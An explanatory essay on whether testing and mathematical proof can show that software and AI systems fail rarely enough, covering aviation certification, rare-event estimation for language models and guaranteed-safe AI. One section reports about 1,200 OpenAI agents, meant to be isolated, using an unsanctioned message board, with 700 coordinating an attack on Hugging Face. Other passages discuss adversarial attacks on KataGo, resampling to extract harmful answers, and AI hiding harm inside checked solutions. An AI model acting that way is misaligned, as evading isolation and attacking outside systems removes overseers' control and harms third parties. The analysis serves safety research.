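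It may still help with a simple monitor that watches a complicated system and steps in when something goes wrong. Rushby reports a mathematical result that lets engineers multiply the chance that the main system fails by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses and the assessor is 99 per cent sure of the monitor, the chance that both fail is at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

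A simple program might be enough to monitor an industrial robot if it only has to check whether the robot's arm has left a marked area. Monitoring a general-purpose AI would take a more complex program, because it would have to recognise every harmful answer or action.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good development practice is evidence of perfection and not of any particular failure rate. This partly solves Rushby's puzzle. The extra reviews at Level A make it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults, but they don't show how often it would fail if it had one. An assessor still has to choose a number, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects the statistics to base it on, not even on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

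### What one failure does to the belief

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program is perfect, and thinks that if it isn't, it fails once in 1,000 uses. It then runs 1,000 times without failing. An imperfect program would manage this with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the assessor's belief in perfection rises to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96.

If the program fails on the next use, the belief drops to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it for that version.

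The failure matters less to someone who never needed the system to be perfect. It raises the assessor's estimate of the chance of failure on the next use from about 0.04 × 0.001, or one in 25,000, to one in 1,000. That might be good enough for an office program, but even one in 25,000 was far too high for a system whose failure could kill everyone.

### The same fault in every copy

When a bolt breaks from wear, a newer bolt of the same design will probably hold, but a new copy of a faulty program will fail in the same circumstances as the old one. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit ran the same program as the main one and shut down for the same reason.

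The output of many AI models is partly random, so the same request can get a harmful answer one time and a harmless one the next. This randomness is little protection against someone who can ask again. If a request gets a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time, someone who tries it a hundred times has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one.

Attackers also make the average failure rate misleading, because it is taken over the situations that come up in ordinary use. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, and nobody is looking for that input, the system fails once in a billion uses. An attacker who knows the input can make the system fail every time, and can tell other people how.

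KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games against it. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well, and human experts could learn to do the same. A follow-up study in 2024 tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained opponents could still beat all of them. KataGo's record against ordinary players was accurate, but it was almost no guide to how the program would do against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

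Most dangerous situations for a driverless car arise by chance, so an average failure rate is a reasonable guide unless someone tries to make the car crash. But people will certainly search for failures in a general-purpose AI that anyone can question. Its developer therefore needs a claim about the worst input a determined attacker could find, which is much closer to a universal claim than to an average.

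### Grounding 6,000 aircraft

Aviation regulators act after a single failure if it suggests a fault in every copy of a design. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of accident records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants.

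Airbus suspected a recent software version, L104, in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt and roll the aircraft. On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day, requiring airlines to fix affected aircraft before their next flight, except for short flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated the work at three hours per aircraft. By 1 December, three days after the announcement, fewer than 100 of the around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification, according to Airbus.

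The regulators acted to prevent future failures. The FAA judged that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop on other aircraft of the same design, and that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overload the structure. The JetBlue flight did not contradict the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours, since nobody died and the aircraft landed safely. But if 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, together they fly about a million hours in three weeks, so even a rare fault would soon have had many more opportunities to cause something worse.

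It is still unclear which of the three findings applies. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, says that no solar particle storm was under way that day. It says that a cosmic ray is more likely to have flipped a bit in the computer's memory, and that the original certification did not fully account for this weakness. If so, the earlier safety claim rested on a false assumption or never covered the case.

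Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, leans towards an ordinary design fault as the explanation. He helped write the current edition of the DO-178 guidelines, and notes that regulators have long published guidance on such particles. The usual defence is to have several computers do the same calculation, so that the others can outvote any computer whose data is corrupted. Daniels suspects L104 added a function the other computers did not check, but says this is a guess. American investigators had not finished their work when he wrote in May 2026.

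### A failure of isolation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a narrower inquiry into an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. It describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used the board, and 700 joined the attack.

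A claim that the agents were isolated applies to every agent at all times, so the first message from one to another refuted it. A low average rate of messages would not have been reassuring, because hundreds of agents were using a way to get data from Hugging Face within hours of one agent finding it.

METR's investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company covered how the agents behaved, but not whether its safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would. They could therefore establish that the agents had not been isolated, but not judge whether they now were. With the A320, by contrast, regulators decided which computers were safe to install. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported.

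### Whether a repair restores the claim

A repaired program is a different program, so strictly speaking it needs a new claim. How much of the old evidence still counts depends on the repair. Most of the affected A320s went back to the previous software version, L103+, which had its own service record. This largely restored an earlier claim, although the failure of L104 is some reason to re-examine the methods that produced it.

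EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July, still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but allows later computers as well as L103+, if Airbus approves them for installation. A new version that restored L104's functions with better protection might well be safer than L103+. But it would start without a service record, and its makers would have to show that they had removed the fault without adding another.

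Repairs usually help. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines, 13 in the first half and three in the second. He still thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of about one in 500 per engine per mission, because some repairs might not have fixed the true cause.

The same reasoning applies to the probability that a program is perfect. Suppose a repair has a 95 per cent chance of removing a fault and a 2 per cent chance of adding a new one. If the program had no other faults, the chance that it is now perfect is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93 per cent, which is higher than the assessor's original 90 per cent. But finding one fault is a reason to suspect more. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the program already had another fault, the chance that it is now perfect falls to about 65 per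 cent.

A software engineer can often repair an ordinary program by changing a few lines and can argue that the rest behaves as before. Developers often correct a neural network by training it further, which changes many of its internal numbers and may alter its answers to questions unrelated to the failure. Less of the evidence gathered before the change then applies to the new version, a problem Koopman also sees with major updates to driverless cars. A developer that retrains its model every month would never have more than a month of use to support its safety claims, unless it could show that the new version behaves like the old one wherever the old one was safe.

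## Whether testing can show that failures are rare enough

A month without a failure is good evidence that a system fails less than once a day, and almost no evidence that it fails less than once in a thousand years. A simple formula gives the strength of a clean record. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when

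p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, an analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because if the rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

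To support a claim that it meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a system would need to run for three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one unit would take about 340,000 years, and a thousand units would take about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini looked at how long a clean record is likely to last. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

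t ÷ (t + s).

After t hours without a failure, the odds of getting through another t hours are therefore even. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another ten is 99 per cent, but the chance of another million is only 0.1 per cent. Even odds of a billion clean hours require a billion clean hours of testing first, or some other reason to trust the system. That reason would have to be very strong, because someone who wants even odds of a million clean hours after testing for only 1,000 must have thought the odds roughly even before the test began.

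A developer's track record is one such reason, but it is weaker than it sounds. If all n systems produced by a development method were good enough, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one is good enough is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes. If "good enough" means at most one failure in a billion hours, confirming those ten successes would itself require watching each system for a very long time.

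### Fixing faults and adding versions

Testing also lets programmers find and remove faults, which makes a program more reliable, but the improvement slows over time because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

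In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, calculated how long such testing would take. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and testing ten thousand would take 114 years. They also extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs in an earlier experiment to the point where each program would meet the requirement. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

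Engineers protect aircraft against broken parts by installing duplicates. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write their own versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in a hundred million hours. Each version fails often enough for testing to measure its failure rate, yet the combination comes close to aviation's standard. If the failures are not independent, two versions could fail together as often as about once in two hundred hours.

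Experiments have found that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In the best known, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Programmers make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini add that versions also fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

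Measuring how often versions fail together raises the same problem, because joint failures can also be too rare to observe in testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million. A team that tested for a century would probably see no joint failure. If it then concluded that the versions were independent, it would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

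### Miles without a death

RAND did a similar calculation for driverless cars in 2016. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Distinguishing between two similar rates takes even more miles, since halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the miles needed.

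Waymo's cars have now driven almost as far as the first figure. But the zero-failure calculation no longer applies to them because they have been in fatal crashes, regardless of who caused those crashes.

### Limits that move

How low a failure rate testing can show depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it, and how confident they need to be. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but in their 2011 review the two said they had proposed no such limit. A reactor's protection system can in principle be a few lines of code, while air traffic control runs on a huge network of interacting programs, so it would be absurd to apply one limit to both.

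By then, fast computers had already made it possible to test some systems for much rarer failures. A reactor may hardly ever need its protection system, but engineers can simulate emergencies continuously. The protection system for one proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. At 1,000 simulated demands a second, three billion would take 35 days. Butler and Finelli had also noticed this exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops from over a million years to about 16 months. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

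But the simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones, and the program that marks the results has to recognise a failure. Even a little doubt about either can undermine a claim that the failure rate is one in a billion.

Some engineers conclude that nobody should assign probabilities to design faults, because calculating them wastes money and encourages self-deception. Others have used the 1993 argument to defend the DO-178 guidelines, which allow software to be certified without a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views. The two camps disagree about which practices make accidents rare enough, and they can't settle that without discussing probabilities. A calculation that shows little ground for confidence in a system before it enters service is useful, even if the result is unwelcome.

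### Billions of trials a day

A general-purpose AI model accumulates trials much faster than an aircraft does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, ChatGPT receives three billion messages in about 29 hours. If none of them led to a certain kind of harm, OpenAI could say with 95 per cent confidence that the harm follows fewer than one message in a billion.

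One failure in a billion messages is a weak standard for a system this busy, because it allows two or three failures a day, or about 900 a year. To expect no more than one failure in ten years, OpenAI would need a rate of about 10⁻¹³ per message. By the rule of three, showing that would take 30 years without a failure. More messages would not shorten this time, because they add evidence and chances to fail in the same proportion. Heavy use helps to establish a rate per message, but showing how often the system will fail over the next ten years still takes more than ten years of observation.

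Most of that evidence also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. If a developer tests a new model on a million messages and sees no failures, the rate could still be three in a million. That rate would cause 7,500 failures on the first day at ChatGPT's volume.

The 29-hour calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people check a random 10,000 messages a day and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate after the first day is 3 in 10,000, and getting it down to one in a billion would take about 820 years. An automatic checker could read every message, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, people would have to go through 250,000 false alarms a day to find a single real failure. A checker that missed half of all failures would only double the upper limit. Missing one kind of failure every time, such as medical advice that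 is wrong but sounds right, would be worse, because a clean record would then be no evidence that such failures are rare.

The mix of messages also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than another because people use it differently. A model's record with students and office workers may not hold once hospitals start using it, and that record is a poor guide to what attackers will find.

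Finally, the model has to stay the same, because retraining makes the old record less relevant. At ChatGPT's volume, a model replaced after 60 days would have handled 150 billion messages. That record could support a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ failures per message, but it would not be complete until the day the model was retired.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have been looking for ways to estimate the rate of such failures before release without waiting for them to happen. One approach, importance sampling, deliberately makes a failure more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and researchers alter a copy to give it once in ten. The copy gives the answer 10,000 times as often, so they count each occurrence as 1/10,000 of a failure. In 500 tries, they would see about 50 harmful answers, which count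 as 0.005 failures. Dividing 0.005 by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 100,000. In practice, many different answers are harmful, and each needs its own correction.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each, but with 74 per cent at least once when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. They then made unsafe copies of the models by adjusting their internal signals. With 500 samples from a copy, they could estimate the original model's rates of compliance down to around one in 10,000, and the estimates generally agreed with the results of sampling the original 10,000 times.

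The rates depended heavily on wording. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply was 5 × 10⁻¹². For an ordinary rewording, it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Ten thousand samples are far too few to check the smaller figure, but even if it is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the gap is so large that a tiny failure rate for one phrasing is a poor guide to the rate for another. The method also needs access to the model's internals and an AI judge to decide what counts as harmful, and the judge makes mistakes.

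Importance sampling can also go wrong without warning. The altered copy may favour one route to harm and almost never take another that the original model takes. The estimate then usually omits the second route, and is much too high on the rare occasions when a sample includes it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage, and looks for small changes to a model's weights that make every route to harm more likely by a similar factor.

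Liu and colleagues avoid altered copies. Their method starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and uses the model's internal signals to group them by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then duplicates answers in the sparse groups that seem more likely to end in harm and drops some from the crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. They prove that the estimated failure rate is right on average even if the signals are poor, although poor signals make any single estimate less precise.

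These methods mostly deal with one request at a time, but a developer needs to know about requests it has never seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), many of them at Anthropic, use a small set of requests to forecast the worst result in a large set. They measure how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour and keep the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and heatwaves, predicts that on a suitable scale the highest values rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the researchers fit that line and extend it. From 900 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of their misuse tests. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, but the others were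 far enough off to make the average error a factor of about 50.

Jones and colleagues extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the mix of requests would not change. They expect the method to work at the scale of real use, which would mean extending a line fitted to ten points from a thousand test requests to billions, a factor of more than a million. The method might work at that scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

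Researchers can check estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion only with very small models. Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They ran models with one, two and four layers on more than four billion random inputs each to find out how often each model's top choice for the next word, or piece of a word, was a particular rare one. They then estimated the same probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using several methods that were allowed only 65,536 runs. All the methods were more accurate than plain sampling.

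Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that methods searching for inputs that trigger the rare output often find none and return an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines pieces of the model's internal signals as if they were independent, overestimates the probability, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, just as nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a one-in-a-billion chance overall. Its estimates are closer to the truth on average but vary more. In a safety check, overestimating the probability of failure is better than underestimating it, and an estimate of zero is the worst error.

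A newer idea is to calculate the probability of failure from the network's structure, without running the network on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that is more efficient than sampling, but so far only on simple, untrained networks with random weights.

None of these methods can estimate the rate of a kind of failure that nobody has described. They can estimate how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas, but only because researchers know to look for that.

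### How reliable AI is now

For everyday tasks, researchers can simply count failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research and office tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Success rates rose a great deal over that period, but the paper's overall reliability score improved only slightly. The agents generally coped when a tool broke, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

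That score doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds. One part of it, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. An agent that improves from always failing to usually succeeding can therefore lose points. Agents may fail less often than they did in 2024 even though the score has risen only slightly. The small gains mean only that it is still hard to predict when agents will fail.

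Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the same five models answered all four variants correctly four times each in 86 per cent of the groups on average.

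If each answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model tends to get some questions wrong repeatedly and the rest right nearly every time. This helps anyone who stays with the easy questions, but it makes asking the same model twice a poor safeguard, for the same reason that separately written programs fail together on hard inputs.

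These questions are harder for models than ordinary use, because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers were right 91 per cent of the time on the original questions.

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, it estimated that the best public model succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long. Models have since managed much longer tasks, but both success rates are very low by engineering standards. The odds of success quadrupled when the task became five times shorter. If that pattern continued, the same model would reach 99 per cent on tasks of about 17 seconds, and one failure in a billion on tasks of about a ten-millionth of a second. No such task exists, so METR's curve can't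 be used to estimate ultra-high reliability.

The more often a system acts, the further a 3 per cent failure rate is from an engineering standard. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) makes this point about image-recognition programs. At ten images a second, a program would have to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet even aviation's loosest limit, one failure in 1,000 hours. The table starts from a 3 per cent failure rate per answer, which is in the middle of the range for the best models on Kelly and colleagues' questions.

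| Standard | Failures allowed per answer or decision | Factors of ten still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest per-use level in the general industrial standard, IEC 61508 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
| One in a billion answers | 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 |
| Aviation's catastrophic limit, at 100 answers an hour | 10⁻¹¹ | 9.5 |
| Aviation's catastrophic limit, at ten decisions a second | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 12 |

### Wrong answers and catastrophes

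The table may make AI look worse than it is, because it compares all failures, including harmless ones such as miscounting coffee mugs, with a limit meant for catastrophes. If only one wrong answer in a million could do serious harm, a 3 per cent failure rate would mean three harmful answers in 100 million, and the gap between AI and the limit would shrink by a factor of a million. But nobody has measured the fraction of wrong answers that could do serious harm, and it depends on what the system can do. Misreading a number might spoil a school essay, but the same mistake by an agent that controls a chemical plant might release a toxic gas.

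An AI system can also do harm while succeeding at its task. A customer-service agent might issue the right refund but expose another customer's records in the process. An agent that helps a criminal plan an attack does serious harm only if its help is good. Succeeding at harmful tasks like this more often makes a system more dangerous, so progress on ordinary benchmarks doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the aviation limit.

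Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for a related reason. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would have an excellent average. They found that the newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. But they ran 26 tasks five times each, which gives only 130 trials. By the rule of three, an agent with no severe violations in 130 trials could still commit one in as many as 2.3 per cent of trials.

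Billions of ordinary conversations can't make up for so small a sample, because a trial counts only if the failure could have happened in it. A request for a recipe gives a model no opportunity to shut down a power grid. Yudkowsky and Russell most fear an AI taking permanent control away from people, and a trial counts for that failure only if the system was capable of doing it. If no system has been capable of it so far, there have been no trials, and the rule of three sets no limit on the failure rate.

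## How far mathematical proof can guarantee safety

Testing mostly tells people about cases like the ones they tried, while a proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Every odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is also odd, so nobody has to go through the odd numbers one by one. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to machines. It proves that for every input in a stated set, a model of the system meets a written specification. In symbols,

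for every x in X, S(x, f(x)) holds,

where X is the set of inputs, f is the model of the system and S is the specification.

A mathematical proof can show that a mathematical model of a system meets a safety specification for every input in a defined set. This rules out any violation within that set, including one that would turn up only once in a billion years. The proof does not cover inputs outside the set, harms that the specification leaves out, or differences between the model and the machine that people actually use. Most disputes about provably safe AI concern these three gaps.

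### One property of a collision-avoidance network

The standard example is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses 45 small neural networks to tell an aircraft whether to turn. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with 300 neurons each, in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

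In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, the third is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the advice is never "clear of conflict". Their exact version, in feet, radians and feet per second, applies when

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800
- the direction is between −0.06 and 0.06, where 0 is straight ahead
- the other aircraft's relative heading is at least 3.10, where π would be exactly opposite
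- this aircraft's speed is at least 980 and the other's is at least 960.

For every such input, the network must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

Katz's team proved this for 42 of the 45 networks and did not test the other three.

The property covers very few of the situations in which aircraft might collide. At those speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart and flying head-on would meet in less than a second. The proof does not cover the same approach at 1,900 feet, so engineers would need many more properties to describe good advice in general. Even good advice might come too late for the aircraft to turn away. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification programs, checks only a network's outputs. A companion competition, which Sasaki and colleagues reported on in 2026, checks how the whole system behaves when a network controls it.

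### How a verifier searches

A verifier searches for an input that meets the conditions but breaks the requirement. Here, that would be a head-on approach in which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. Many verifiers first search directly, by repeatedly making small changes to an input to lower that score. Finding a counterexample shows that the property is false, but if this search fails, the verifier still has to show that none exists.

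Each neuron in these networks computes max(0, z), so it either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. If a verifier knew which neurons were on, the whole network would reduce to simple linear formulas. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, so verifiers first try to calculate limits on what the network can output. A tiny network shows how this works:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), for x between −1 and 1.

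Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is never more than 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, but this bound is too loose. The verifier splits the problem in two. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first term is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. This completes the proof. The method, called branch and bound, saves work because the verifier splits only the cases where its bounds are too loose.

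### How large a network verifiers can attempt

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first verifiers took from a few seconds to several days to check each property, and did not finish some. The VNN-COMP competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

The largest network in the 2026 neural network verification competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same maximum size for the year before. Verifiers check whether small changes to some or all of the pixels in a single picture could alter the classifier's answer. The biggest language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

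Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than the simple networks in ACAS Xu. The two transformers in a benchmark for testing verification have only about 70,000 parameters each, because its designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The two models classify about 60 per cent of their test pictures correctly.

Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95 per cent of a standard set of small pictures. In the 2026 competition, one network trained to be easier to verify got 84 per cent right. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed slightly. Another network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, got 57 per cent right, with proofs for 35 per cent.

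The benchmark closest to a chatbot checks whether a small network recognises certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

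### Guaranteed safe AI

People usually care less about a network's outputs than about what those outputs lead to, such as a collision. To prove anything about that, engineers also need a model of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
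- a safety specification, which states exactly which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or some other quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. Its co-authors include Russell, who proposed the limit of one in 100 million on the risk of extinction. Ad hoc testing is at Level 1, and automated attempts to provoke a failure are at Level 4. The paper's programme needs Level 8 or above, where the developer can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour the check has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, but that limit doesn't have to be zero, so the programme can work with a numerical limit on risk and doesn't depend on certainty.

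The world model can also be uncertain. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that the system is safe for n steps according to the model. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand.

Some tasks suit this approach well. If an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification can simply be that the new program must behave like the old one. For a driverless car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook, models of other road users, and monitors that hand control to a simpler backup system when the models' assumptions stop holding.

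They also find encouragement in the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system before relying on it, but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers still add safety margins in case their models are wrong.

*Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI systems is to build them so that they provably meet human requirements, and that AI will soon make this practical. It proposes proving the safety of hardware as well as software, starting with simple chips and sensors and combining them into larger systems. Such hardware might include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably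 stop working outside a permitted area.

### The critics and the reply

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a supporter of the programme, singles out Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson mainly objects that a proof applies to a model, and that models of the physical world are "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain". His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that certain errors in the code would not make its software fail. They had not proved that it would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

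Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the state of the world accurately enough to start such a model. Even if someone proved that a DNA synthesiser was safe, its buyer would still have to check whether the machine matched the one in the proof. He expects no strong guarantees for DNA synthesisers, drones or chatbots, and thinks a guarantee against losing control of AI is even less likely.

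The reply to the first objection is that a model can be imprecise and still be reliable, as long as it never rules out something that could really happen. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. The reply proposes checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting any virus that might be able to enter them. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it is much easier than simulating a body.

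That answers the demand for a perfect simulation, but doesn't show that the easier check would work. The check would need a complete list of the surface proteins and a method that never misses a dangerous match, and it wouldn't catch a toxin that does harm without entering a cell.

Critics also worry that any guarantee would last only a short time. The reply describes an arrangement that needs only a short guarantee. For example, a capable but untrusted controller runs a power plant while a simple, trusted one stands by. The verifier checks only that for the next two steps the plant will stay in a state from which the simple controller could recover. If it can't confirm this, the simple controller takes over. This works well for systems with a safe state to return to, such as a power plant that can shut down. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple option.

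Another worry is that a very intelligent AI could hide something harmful inside a solution that passes the check. The proposed defence is to accept a solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution is correct. The AI could then give only the right answer or no answer, which leaves it almost no room to hide anything. But many practical problems, such as writing a program, have a huge number of correct solutions.

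One proposal for verifying that a buyer's machine matches the proof combines cryptographic checks with hardware that reveals tampering. This helps only if the buyer can trust that hardware.

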